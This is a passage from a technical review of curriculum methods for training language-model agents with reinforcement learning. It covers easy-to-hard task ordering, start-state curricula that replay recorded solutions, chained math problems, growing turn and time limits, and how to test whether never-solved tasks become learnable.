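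SOAR uses a lot of compute for what it achieves. One run with a small model took two to two and a half days on 32 data-centre GPUs. Where easier problems already exist, using them takes far less compute, and 128 of them did slightly better than SOAR on MATH. SOAR's result matters more in areas without such problems, because it shows that a model can write useful stepping stones for problems it cannot solve. The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself.

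### Should the easier tasks come first?

Training on easy problems first might help if easy and hard problems interfere with each other, but the evidence on order is inconsistent. On puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 44.8% for a model trained on puzzles with two or three people before puzzles with four or five. Training on a mix of both from the start gave 41.2%, and the untrained model scored 31.0%.

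Sundaram and colleagues found that on MATH, training on easier problems first worked better than mixing them with the harder ones. Mixing worked better on HARP and OlympiadBench, where training on the easier problems first improved performance briefly before it dropped sharply.

Sancaktar and colleagues compared switching gradually from easy to hard problems with switching abruptly. The model solved more of its training problems with the gradual switch, which kept easier problems in training for longer. However, the chains improved benchmark results more consistently when the switch was abrupt, though the gains were still modest. Keeping easier problems in the mixture can preserve useful skills, but it also gives those problems more influence over the updates.

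### What could reconcile the results

The experiments used different models, problems and measures, so any common explanation of their results is an inference. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether the easier task requires the same strategy as the target and whether the model ever completes the target by chance.

| Experiment | Same strategy as the target? | Training on the target alone | Effect of easier tasks |
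|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs with five branches of five nodes | Yes | No success | Target solved |
| Graphs with two branches or two-node paths | No | No success | No help |
| Qu and colleagues' easy mathematics problems | Not by design | Considerable improvement | Harmful |
| Sundaram and colleagues' ordinary MATH problems | Probably in part | Little improvement | Helpful |

If the model never completes the target task, training on that task alone achieves nothing, so adding easier tasks can't disrupt any progress. But the easier tasks help only if they teach a strategy that the target needs. If the model sometimes completes the target, it can learn directly from those successes, and unrelated easier tasks may do more harm than good.

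The second condition does not fully explain why the two mathematics experiments had different results. Both models began with success rates below 1% on their hard problems, but only Qu and colleagues' model improved much when trained on those problems alone. A more capable model may learn more from its first few successes.

The two experiments also tested models on different kinds of problems. Qu and colleagues used the hard problems that their model had trained on, where finding and reinforcing one solution can be enough. Sundaram and colleagues used new hard problems, which require a more general ability. Easier training problems also helped Qu and colleagues' model on new competition problems, although most of those were easier than the hard problems it had trained on. A better test would use one model, vary both conditions, and give the target the same number of rollouts each time.

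### What may differ for agents

A recent robot-control experiment is closer to the long tasks of agents. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter language model on simulated tasks with a terminal reward in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. The model receives camera images, reasons about the task and chooses the next position of the robot's gripper, then observes the result and continues.

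Before training, the model completed about 2% of the episodes in three sets of tasks and 0.4% in a fourth set of longer ones. After training on only the first three sets, it completed 39.0% of the longer tasks. Tang and colleagues then added the longer tasks to the training set, and the model's success rate on them rose to 53.2%.

They argue that the untrained model succeeded too rarely on the longer tasks to learn them directly. This is plausible, but they don't report results from training on those tasks alone, and Qu and colleagues' model learned a good deal from a starting success rate of 0.6%. Training on the easier tasks clearly transferred to the longer ones, though it may not have been necessary.

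Results on a different simulated robot, with two arms, fit the idea that shared strategies matter. Training on the original tasks, with none on the new robot, raised the model's success rate at picking up objects from 10.7% to 39.9%, but its success rate at pushing three blocks into line with a set square rose only from 13.0% to 17.0%. The original tasks involved a lot of picking up and placing, which may explain the difference.

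Skills learned on easier tasks may transfer more often for agents that use software than in mathematics, because many software tasks share actions such as searching for a record or reading an error message. But easier tasks can teach shortcuts. If the answer in the easier tasks is always in the first document the agent opens, the agent may learn to stop searching after one document, much as the graph model learned to check only two branches.

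An agent may also fail because it lacks a fact about its environment, such as the name of a tool that only one document mentions. An easier task might then help only if it requires finding the same document. SENTINEL's easier variants are meant to work this way.

Interference from easier tasks may also matter less on long tasks, because an agent that never finishes by chance has little progress to disrupt. Like POPE, a start-state curriculum gives such an agent the opening of a solution, but it replays the opening instead of showing it in the prompt.

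## Does starting near the goal, or with shorter tasks, help on long ones?

A start-state curriculum lets the agent practise the end of a long task first and moves the starting point back as it improves. In agent experiments, this has raised success on whole tasks from the normal start, but the researchers first needed a successful rollout of every training task. A curriculum can also keep the normal start and begin with shorter tasks or tighter limits. This approach needs no worked solution, and its clearest results come from chains of school mathematics problems.

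### Working outward from the goal

The idea of starting near the goal comes from robotics. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot arm to place a ring over a peg. Random movements almost never succeed, so the arm learns almost nothing from a reward given only at the end. Rewarding it for bringing the ring closer to the bottom of the peg also fails, because the arm learns to put the ring down beside the peg instead of lifting it over the top.

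*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* starts training with the ring already in place. A few random movements take it to nearby positions, and the arm practises from those. The method keeps the positions from which the arm succeeds sometimes but not always, then makes more random movements from them, so the starting positions gradually move farther from the goal. It also returns to old positions so that the arm can still succeed from them.

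The method needs only one example of the finished state and no demonstration. However, the researchers must be able to place the robot in any state, and random movements must be able to lead from the goal back to the normal start. Customer-service tasks fail the second condition, since random tool calls won't undo a filed return. A language-model agent also needs a conversation that leads up to its starting point. Most methods for such agents therefore work backward along a recorded successful rollout.

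Starting near the goal can help because the agent never has to learn from a success rate near zero. In the earlier fifty-step example, each step succeeds with probability 0.9. If a program replays the first forty steps, the agent completes the last ten 35% of the time, and nearly every group of eight is mixed. If practice then raises the reliability of those ten steps to 0.99 each, the agent succeeds about 32% of the time when the start moves back by ten more steps, even if the new steps are no more reliable than before. If each new set of ten steps improves in the same way before the start moves again, the agent has a 23% success rate when it reaches the original start.

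### Three rules for moving the start

Kim and colleagues tested this on BFCL, where a user makes several requests in one conversation, and on AppWorld. They call the recorded rollout a guide. The agent sees the replayed actions and responses as its own history, but not the rest of the guide. The usual terminal reward covers the whole attempt, but the update applies only to what the agent wrote itself.

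The agent can take over either between the user's requests or between single tool calls. For example, if the user asks for a payment, the agent might take over after the guide has looked up the recipient and only make the transfer. Across the 100 training tasks, there were 366 possible starts between requests and 557 when starts between calls were included. Kim and colleagues compared three rules for choosing among them:

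- The threshold rule looks at the latest group of 16 attempts. It moves the start earlier after 12 or more successes and later after one or none. Otherwise, it leaves the start where it is.
- The uniform rule picks a start at random and ignores the results.
- The bandit rule counts successes and failures for each start of each task. From these counts, it draws a plausible success rate p for every start and calculates 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16, the chance of a mixed group. It then picks the earliest start whose chance is within 0.1 of the best one. One time in ten, it instead picks a start it has tried least.

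The preference for early starts matters because the chance of a mixed group of 16 is above 0.9 for any success rate between about 13% and 87%. Once the counts are large, the bandit rule therefore picks a start with a 15% success rate over a later start with a 50% success rate, which lets the agent practise more of the task with almost the same chance of a learning signal.

### What the guided starts achieved

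Kim and colleagues tested every model from the original start, without a guide. The table gives average success rates over three attempts at each of 100 BFCL tasks not in the training set.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 22.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Threshold, between requests, first start at the beginning | 22.0% | 53.7% | 55.0% |
| Threshold, between requests, first start near the end | 24.3% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
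| Bandit, between requests | 23.0% | 57.7% | 53.0% |
| Threshold, between calls | 23.3% | 54.3% | 56.0% |
| Uniform, between calls | 29.0% | 56.7% | 56.0% |
| Bandit, between calls | 30.0% | 60.0% | 60.7% |

The bandit rule with starts between calls beat GRPO by 5.7 to 8.7 percentage points at all three model sizes. The 8B model succeeded in 182 of 300 attempts with the bandit rule and 156 of 300 with GRPO. At that size, the bandit rule beat DAPO by only two points. Kim and colleagues trained each version once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. The consistent gain over GRPO across model sizes is better evidence than the gap at any one size.

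Under the same threshold rule, starting near the end worked better than starting at the beginning, probably because an agent that starts at the beginning has to fail whole groups of attempts before the curriculum moves it to an easier point. More closely spaced starts did not help by themselves. With the threshold rule, starts between calls did slightly worse than starts between requests at all three sizes.

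At 1.7B, the uniform rule produced most of the bandit rule's gain without using any results, which suggests that much of the benefit at that size comes from practising from many different starting points. Adapting to the agent added more for the larger models, 3.3 points at 4B and 4.7 at 8B.

Guided training also left fewer groups in which every attempt failed. For the 8B model, the share of such groups fell from 33% at the first measurement to 12% by the end with the bandit rule, and from 43% to 23% with GRPO. Part of this difference would appear even if the agent had learned nothing extra, because guided attempts have less left to do. The evidence that it did learn more comes from the unassisted scores.

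Agents trained with the bandit rule also repeated themselves less across attempts. With GRPO, the 8B model solved 52.0% of tasks on an average attempt and 54% at least once in three attempts, so extra attempts hardly helped. With the bandit rule, the figures were 60.7% and 73%.

On the three kinds of BFCL task absent from training, the bandit rule again beat GRPO at every size, scoring 19.8%, 42.7% and 49.7% against GRPO's 15.7%, 40.3% and 45.7%. The other rules were less reliable. At 4B, both the uniform rule (36.9%) and the threshold rule between requests (34.7%) scored below GRPO.

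On AppWorld, Kim and colleagues tested only the threshold rule, using the 8B model and starts between blocks of code. Success rose from 43.1% with GRPO to 47.2% on the normal test set, and from 20.9% to 22.3% on the harder one. Training took about 21% less GPU time because the agent generated less of each task itself. These gains are smaller than the best gains on BFCL, and again each comes from one run.

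### Giving each task a suitable amount of help

A single schedule for all tasks can give too much help on some and too little on others. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agent-G²* using ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores. Halfway through training, when their 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded about half the time without help, they had it attempt each task 32 times from each of several starting points. They then checked how often different schedules chose a starting point from which the agent succeeded 40% to 60% of the time.

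Schedules that shorten the replayed part by a fixed plan did so for only 15% to 23% of groups, and mostly gave too much help. A schedule that adjusts one shared starting point to keep average success near 50% did so for 62%. Searching for the right start for each task also worked poorly unless the researchers ran many extra attempts. With four attempts at every candidate start, training used twice as many rollouts, and the search still chose a bad start for 47% of tasks.

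Agent-G² uses results from normal training instead. It groups tasks by the length of their recorded solution and centres the share of the solution to replay on

shared level + λ(0.5 − the group's recent success rate)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The shared level rises when the whole batch does badly and falls when it does well. For each task, the method draws the actual share at random around this centre, with a wider spread when success rates within the group vary more.

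The agent scored 95.3% with the randomness, compared with 89.8% when it always started from the centre. Treating all tasks as one group, which meant choosing a starting point for the average task, lowered the overall score to 89.1%. The drop was largest on the longest tasks, which involve two objects, where the score fell from 94.7% to 65.4%.

### Separate credit for getting there and for finishing

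As the start moves back, the reward again has to cover more steps, so the credit-assignment problem returns. Du and colleagues address this in *Depth Before Breadth*. They define the agent's capability region as the situations from which it completes the task with at least a chosen probability, 60% on ALFWorld and 78% on the WebShop simulation. An agent just outside the region may be far from the goal but only a few actions from the region. Its problem then splits into reaching the region and finishing the task from there.

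The curriculum moves the start back three steps at a time. From each new start, the agent makes eight runs of five actions, called prefixes. Prefixes with the same actions count as reaching the same endpoint. From each distinct endpoint, the agent tries twice to finish the task, and these attempts are called suffixes.

Suppose the task is to put a chilled apple on the counter, and the eight prefixes reach three endpoints:

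| Endpoint | Prefixes | Results of two suffixes | Estimated success rate | Advantage for the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still searching the cupboards | 5 | Fail, fail | 0 | −0.25 |
| Holding the apple, far from the fridge | 2 | Succeed, fail | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Holding the apple at the fridge | 1 | Succeed, succeed | 1 | +0.75 |

The average estimated success rate over the endpoints of all eight prefixes is (5 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/8 = 0.25. A prefix's advantage is its own endpoint's rate minus this average, so finding the apple gets a positive advantage and searching the cupboards gets a negative one.

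A suffix's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other suffixes from the same endpoint. From the middle endpoint, the successful suffix gets +1 and the failed one −1. At the other two endpoints, both suffixes had the same result, so their advantages are zero.

The update then joins each prefix to one randomly chosen suffix that starts where the prefix ends. If a rollout finds the apple but fails to finish, its first five actions get +0.25 and the rest get −1. In an ordinary GRPO group where two of eight rollouts succeeded, every action in a failed rollout like this one would get −0.58, including those that found the apple.

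Two suffixes give only a rough estimate of how often the agent succeeds from an endpoint. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate will be 0% or 100% in half of all cases. And if every suffix from every endpoint fails, all the advantages are zero, as in GRPO. The recorded solution keeps the agent close enough to situations it can finish from.

### Leaving the recorded solutions behind

Training along a recorded solution teaches the agent to handle the situations in that solution, but a real attempt may lead to different ones. On WebShop, the eight prefixes in each group reached about four distinct endpoints on average at the start of the backward stage and 2.2 at the end. By then, all eight had identical actions in 46% of groups.

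Du and colleagues therefore stop using the recorded solutions once the agent can reliably complete most training tasks from their normal start. The agent then begins every attempt at the normal start, and the method splits the agent's rollouts into prefixes and suffixes. The prefixes grow by three actions whenever the number of distinct endpoints stops changing. Early in this stage, the average number of endpoints rose to 6.7.

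In an ablation on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the backward stage alone reached 68.8%. Adding the stage without recorded solutions raised this to 74.7%, using the paired advantages in the backward stage raised it to 76.6%, and using them in both stages raised it to 80.2%. The later stage therefore added 5.9 points, and the paired advantages added 5.5.

### Is it more than imitation?

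Both methods did much better than GRPO from the normal start. The table also includes two comparison agents from Wang, Miao and colleagues, one that only imitated the recorded solutions and one trained using the schedule with one shared starting point.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| Imitation only | 56.3% | 64.9% | 69.5% | 79.7% |
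| Shared start, adjusted to success rate | 93.8% | 92.9% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Agent-G² | 95.3% | 98.4% | 78.9% | 84.4% |
| *Depth Before Breadth* | 90.1% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |

The comparison with GRPO favors the start-state curricula, because they use recorded solutions and GRPO doesn't. This matters more on WebShop than on ALFWorld. On ALFWorld, imitation alone did worse than GRPO, so it can't explain scores above 90%. On WebShop, imitation alone beat GRPO by 12.7 points at 1.5B and 13.6 at 7B, and Agent-G² improved on imitation by only 4.7 points at 7B.

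Neither comparison includes a fairer baseline, which would imitate the solutions first and then train with ordinary GRPO, as most of the web agents described earlier did. Agent-G² also trains the agent to imitate the replayed steps, and without this its ALFWorld score falls from 95.3% to 86.7%. The experiments by Kim and colleagues don't have this complication, since their agents never train on the replayed actions, but their gains are smaller.

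The table doesn't establish which start-state method is best, because Du and colleagues took their baseline scores from earlier papers and measured variation by testing one trained model three times. The simple shared schedule came within two points of Agent-G² on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, so almost any sensible way of starting episodes late in the task may give much of the benefit.

### Chaining short problems into long ones

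The opposite approach starts at the task's normal beginning and extends the task forward. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) does this by joining primary-school mathematics problems so that each answer becomes a number in the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, which makes $10. A wallet then costs ten times that amount, and a girl who has half the price and receives $45 from her family still needs $5. Finally, a man writes a letter of that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model has to solve the whole chain in one response, and only the last answer earns a reward.

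In one run, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five, with 200 updates at each length. Three other runs with the same amount of compute used only single problems, only chains of five, or a random mixture of lengths. The table shows accuracy on new chains.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
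| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Mixed lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Increasing length | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Increasing the chain length during training nearly tripled accuracy on chains of four and five. It also helped a little on lengths the model had never practised, raising accuracy on chains of six from 0% to 3.5%. The trained model still beat the original on chains of six to eight when both models had 128 attempts, so training did more than make the model produce the same solutions more consistently.

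Training on single problems barely improved performance on longer chains. This counts against the idea that making each step more reliable is enough to make long tasks possible. Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Substituting a new number into a problem can also make it harder, which may explain some of the gap.

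The mixed-length result is weak evidence that training must go in order of length. That model was trained on short chains too, yet it did far worse on chains of two than it had before training, so something beyond a lack of reward on the longest chains seems to have gone wrong in the run. Mixtures of easy and hard problems also worked well in the graph experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh.

The curriculum also improved results on ordinary competition problems. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while results on geometry and a simulation game got slightly worse. All of these tasks require a single written answer, with no environment to act in.

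### Why gradual lengthening should need fewer attempts

Motwani and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let q_j be the probability that step j is correct if all earlier steps were. The model completes the first h steps with probability

s_h = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_h

An agent that completes tasks of h steps with probability s_h succeeds about N × s_h times in a batch of N attempts. Motwani and colleagues show that if only complete success earns a reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update, which compares the useful part of the gradient with its random variation, grows in proportion to this number. To keep the ratio constant, training directly on tasks of H steps needs a batch size proportional to 1/s_H, which grows exponentially with H.

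The curriculum adds one step at a time and moves on only when the newest step is correct with probability 1 − ε. Completing all H steps with probability c requires (1 − ε)^H ≥ c, which gives ε ≈ −ln(c)/H. Near the end of each stage, at least a fraction c of attempts reach the newest step, but only about a fraction ε of those fail there. Learning the step depends on comparing these failures with successes, so the batch size has to grow in proportion to 1/ε, which is only linear in H.

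The table compares the two quantities when each step starts with a reliability of 0.9 and the target is a final success rate of 60%.

| Steps in the task | Direct training, 1/s_H | Gradual lengthening, 1/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 20 |
| 50 | 194 | 98 |
| 100 | 37,649 | 196 |

By these numbers, doubling the task from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the batch needed for direct training by 194 but only doubles the one needed for the curriculum. The possible improvement from each direct update also shrinks with the square of the success rate. The numbers leave out constant factors, and the curriculum needs such batches at every length, so they don't show how long a task must be before the curriculum needs fewer samples overall. According to the same analysis, rewarding every correct step would give the same advantage as the curriculum.

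The proof makes several strong assumptions:

- Each length has its own parameters, apart from one shared set for the basic skill. Training on short chains therefore cannot teach the special skills of long ones, or interfere with them.
- The model does not forget earlier steps while it learns later ones.
- At the beginning, every step succeeds with a probability that is neither close to zero nor close to one.
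- The gradient for a step does not shrink too quickly as the step becomes reliable.

In a real network, tasks of all lengths share parameters, which can cause problems such as the ray interference that Qu and colleagues described. The third assumption matters most for tasks the agent has never solved. It covers tasks that fail because many fairly reliable steps must all go right. If the agent can't do one of the steps at all, for example because it doesn't know that a tool exists, the curriculum stops making progress when it reaches that step.

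### Raising the limit on turns or time

Most agent tasks are harder to divide than a chain of mathematics problems. If the agent stops halfway through the water-bottle order, the verifier has no finished result to check. Many agent methods therefore leave the tasks unchanged and limit how long the agent may work on each one, then raise the limit during training. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) starts with few turns so that the agent first learns to do simple tasks efficiently, then allows more turns at regular intervals.

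With a terminal reward, such a limit doesn't make any task easier, and a task that needs 30 turns will always fail under a limit of 10. The limit reduces the compute used on long failures, and most of the learning signal comes from tasks the agent can finish quickly. Early in training, it therefore works much like a filter for easy tasks.

Avoiding long failures can still help. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that use images as well as text, gradually raises the turn limit to 75 because extra turns early in training mostly prolong failed attempts. A run that allowed 75 turns from the start initially scored about the same as one with 25 turns, then got worse. Both runs used distillation, in which the agent learns to match another model's output, so they don't directly test the schedule in reinforcement learning.

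Raising the turn limit also stops helping at some point. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained agents with different fixed limits on AppWorld and BFCL, and found that success levelled off while compute kept rising. Their method adjusts the limit using the agent's own successes. It takes the number of turns within which 90% of recent successful rollouts finish, adds a fixed allowance, and moves the current limit part of the way towards that total. If 90% of successes take 18 turns or fewer and the allowance is five, the limit moves towards 23.

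Basing the turn limit on the lengths of successful attempts saved up to 25% of the tokens per training step on AppWorld and gave the best success rates in the comparison. But tasks the agent has never solved don't affect the limit. If one of them needs 40 turns and every task the agent can solve takes fewer than 20, the limit may settle below 40 and make the longer task impossible.

### KLong's longer time limits

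In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) extended time limits on much longer tasks. Their 106-billion-parameter agent reads a machine-learning paper and tries to reproduce its results in code, which can take more than 12 hours. They first trained it to imitate thousands of rollouts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then used reinforcement learning with a time limit raised from two to four to six hours.

A language model grades the code against a detailed list of criteria and gives partial credit for an incomplete reproduction, so an attempt cut off after two hours can still earn some reward. This avoids the problem of combining short time limits with terminal rewards, where unfinished attempts earn nothing.

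| Stage of training | Score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| General training on examples | 38.6 |
| Imitation of long rollouts | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Reinforcement learning added 6.7 points, compared with 17.3 from imitating long rollouts. Liu and colleagues attribute the 6.7 points to gradually extending the time limit, but their ablation has no run with a six-hour limit throughout. Some or all of the gain could come from more reinforcement learning, or from allowing six hours. PaperBench also has only 20 papers, and scores on single papers vary widely between models.

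Reinforcement learning made little difference on other benchmarks. The agent solved 314 of 500 software repair tasks, up from 304, and eight of 48 hard terminal tasks, up from seven. On PaperBench, it still scored below Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 69.8 and had supplied the rollouts the agent imitated.

### Hasn't someone already solved the task?

The main objection to start-state curricula is that they seem to require successful rollouts, which are what they are supposed to produce. Kim and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Wang, Miao and colleagues all use a successful rollout for each training task, so they have nothing to replay if nobody has completed the target task.

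One reply is that a single success is enough, and search can find it. In the fifty-step example, the agent needs about 200 attempts to succeed once. GRPO would also find that success, but would use it for only one update and might then need another 200 attempts to find the next. A start-state curriculum can save the successful rollout and let the agent keep practising from up to 49 points along it.

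CRPS, another method that restarts the agent partway through successful rollouts, provides some evidence for this. Du and colleagues say its curriculum comes directly from the results of interaction. On ALFWorld, it reached 83.0% success with the smaller model and 86.0% with the larger one, compared with 72.8% and 77.6% for GRPO. But ALFWorld is a fairly easy case because the untrained models already succeeded 4% and 15% of the time. On the hundred-step example, the first success would take about 38,000 attempts, and if the agent never tries one of the necessary actions, no amount of search will be enough.

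The first success can also come from a stronger model. Kim and colleagues suggest generating guides this way and checking them in the environment, but haven't tested this. Generated tasks often include a solution, as in SENTINEL and the Self-Challenging Agent, and a start-state curriculum could replay these solutions with little extra work. Replaying a guide might still put the agent in situations it would never reach by itself, which is one reason for Du and colleagues' later stage without recorded solutions.

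The objection is also weaker when the aim is to complete similar tasks rather than one particular task. Kim and colleagues had guides for 100 BFCL tasks, and their agents improved on 100 others that had no guides. A company could have people complete a hundred cases, train an agent on them, and use it on the rest. This only works if the new cases need similar skills, so it doesn't help with a task unlike any that people have solved.

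Hints are another way to help an agent without replaying a solution. In *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026), the environment suggested useful actions early in training and gave more informative responses later. Average scores rose by 0.7 to 4.6 points in all six comparisons. Some agents became worse at noticing that a request lacked necessary information, perhaps because they had learned to follow suggestions. Suggesting a useful action also usually requires some knowledge of the solution.

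Even when researchers have a successful rollout, they have to return the environment to the same state each time. That is simple for a test database, but a live website may have changed since the recording, and a customer simulated by a language model may answer the same question differently. On tasks as long as KLong's, replaying hours of experiments for every attempt would also take too long, so researchers would have to save copies of the whole working environment at many points during the rollout.

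## Do these methods make hard tasks learnable or change which tasks are learned?

An agent's average success rate can rise even if it makes no progress on tasks it has never solved, so testing whether hard tasks have become learnable requires measuring success on a fixed set of them. The clearest result from such a set comes from a game-playing agent. Experiments with language-model agents leave the question mostly open.

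### A test that separates the two

The test has four steps:

1. The untrained agent attempts a large pool of tasks many times. The researchers keep the tasks that it never completes but that have a known solution.
2. The same untrained agent makes a fresh batch of attempts at these tasks, which gives a baseline.
3. One copy of the agent trains with the curriculum and another without it. Both have the same total budget, which includes the cost of writing and checking new tasks.
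4. Both copies attempt the fixed set again, from the normal start and without hints.

The fresh attempts matter because an agent may be able to solve a task it has never solved before. After 16 failures in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence), and after 128 failures it could be as high as 2.3%. When Lu and colleagues gave their untrained model eight more attempts at each mathematics problem it had failed, it solved 9.5% of them.

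Pass@k suits this test because it shows how many tasks have come within reach, even if the agent still fails them most of the time. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all failures. If two of 64 attempts succeed, pass@8 is about 24%.

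Total computation is harder to match between methods than the number of updates. Wang, Lu and colleagues used the same training settings for SENTINEL and GRPO, but SENTINEL also needed Kimi K3 to analyse rollouts and carry out 114 task-writing jobs in the main banking run. A stricter comparison would give GRPO enough extra rollouts to match that additional computation.

### How an average can hide the difference

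Suppose an agent usually completes 30 of 100 tasks, sometimes completes another 40 and never completes the remaining 30. The table compares plain GRPO with two hypothetical curricula. For simplicity, tasks in the same row have the same success rate.

| | Before training | GRPO | Curriculum A | Curriculum B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks it usually completes | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 40 tasks it sometimes completes | 30% | 45% | 60% | 45% |
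| 30 tasks it never completes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Average success on all 100 | 36% | 45% | 51% | 48% |
| Pass@8 on all 100 | 68% | 70% | 70% | 87% |

Curriculum A has the highest average, but the agent still can't complete any of the 30 hard tasks. Curriculum B averages three points lower but is the only one that made hard tasks learnable. Pass@8 shows this difference because the agent could already complete nearly all of the middle 40 tasks within eight attempts, so more practice on them hardly changes pass@8.

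### Fixed targets in a survival game

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) came close to running this test in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, but their agent was not a language model. They trained a neural network to play Craftax, a game of gathering materials, making tools and fighting creatures. The agent received a goal in words and a reward of 1 for reaching it. The researchers chose four targets from a list of 256 goals: reaching the dungeon, defeating a skeleton, holding 64 pieces of wood and placing a furnace.

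Their curriculum builds on absolute learning progress, which measures how much the agent's success on a goal has recently changed in either direction. This signal is zero for a goal the agent has never reached. Before training, the researchers therefore asked a language model which goals would help with which others once learned. Each goal's priority is roughly

priority = recent progress × (importance + α × downstream potential)

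where downstream potential is high if the goal leads towards important goals that the agent has not yet mastered, and α sets how much this counts. When 64 pieces of wood was the target, the curriculum first practised collecting smaller amounts, then moved to the target as those became reliable. The language model also judged which skills the agent needed before direct practice on a goal was worthwhile, and about a tenth of training went to goals selected this way.

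The table gives average success on three of the targets over five runs, after about 1.5 billion steps in the game.

| Target | Training on the target only | Learning progress only | Full curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |

On the skeleton target, the full curriculum learned faster than learning progress alone but finished at about the same level. Training only on the skeleton ended at zero.

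For the wood and furnace targets, this is good evidence that a curriculum made hard tasks learnable. All methods had the same number of steps, and those that ignored downstream potential, including picking goals at random and favouring goals of medium difficulty, ended at zero on both targets. Practice on easier goals was therefore not enough unless those goals led towards the target. Results varied considerably between runs, and the step count did not include the language model's work before training.

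The results differed when all 256 goals counted equally. The agent trained with the full curriculum learned somewhat faster than the one trained with learning progress alone, but both reached a similar level. About 94% of the goals achieved by at least one agent were achieved by both, so the extra guidance sped up learning without broadening it. The gap was larger for an agent that could reuse behaviour learned for one goal while pursuing another. That agent had some success on 41.3% of goals with the full curriculum, compared with 31.6% with learning progress alone. Whether a curriculum extends what an agent can do may therefore depend on how well the agent can reuse what it has learned.

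### What SENTINEL's group counts show

None of the experiments with language-model agents described so far tracked a fixed set of never-solved tasks in this way. The closest substitute is SENTINEL's record of how many groups of eight attempts all passed, all failed or had mixed results.

| Training | All-pass groups | Mixed groups | All-fail groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, GRPO | 20.1% | 57.7% | 22.2% |
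| Banking, SENTINEL | 17.4% | 61.2% | 21.5% |
| Retail, GRPO | 41.0% | 56.6% | 2.4% |
| Retail, SENTINEL | 33.1% | 64.1% | 2.8% |
| Airline, GRPO | 45.3% | 43.0% | 11.8% |
| Airline, SENTINEL | 32.3% | 56.7% | 11.0% |

In the airline tasks, the share of mixed groups rose by 13.7 points, almost entirely because the share of all-pass groups fell by 13.0 points. Fewer all-pass groups accounted for the whole gain in retail and about three-quarters of the gain in banking. SENTINEL mainly moved rollouts from tasks the agent always completed to new tasks it sometimes completed. This makes better use of the rollouts, but the share that went to groups with no success hardly changed.

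Results on the original tasks alone give some evidence in SENTINEL's favour. On the original banking tasks, 19.0% of groups failed every attempt with SENTINEL, compared with 22.2% with GRPO. The overall share stayed higher because 24.9% of groups on the generated tasks failed, and generated tasks made up roughly 40% of all groups. The SENTINEL agent may therefore have started to solve some original tasks that the GRPO agent kept failing. On the original airline tasks, the shares were nearly equal (11.7% and 11.8%).

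The easier variants of never-solved banking tasks provide more direct evidence. By step 45, Kimi K3 had carried out 18 jobs to write such variants. Fifteen variants passed the checks, 14 entered training, and eight of those produced at least one mixed group. In those eight cases, SENTINEL turned a task the agent had always failed into one it could learn from. The agent failed every attempt in the first group for six of the 14 variants, so many were still too hard at first.

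When Wang, Lu and colleagues kept only the path for partly solved tasks, the share of groups on generated tasks in which every attempt failed rose from 24.9% to 32.2%. They attribute the rise to the lack of easier variants. The test score hardly changed, as the earlier ablation showed.

### Why group counts cannot settle it

These figures count groups, not tasks, so they cannot show whether the agent later solved the original never-solved tasks. For example, 11 tasks that the agent never solves produce 220 all-fail groups if each comes up 20 times among 1,000 training groups, but only 187 if each comes up 17 times.

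Tasks that the agent sometimes solves also produce all-fail groups. With eight attempts per group, every attempt fails in 17% of groups at a 20% success rate and in 1.7% at a 40% success rate. The share of all-fail groups can therefore fall solely because the agent improves on tasks it could already sometimes solve. A mixed group on an easier variant shows that the agent can sometimes complete that variant, not that it can complete the original task.

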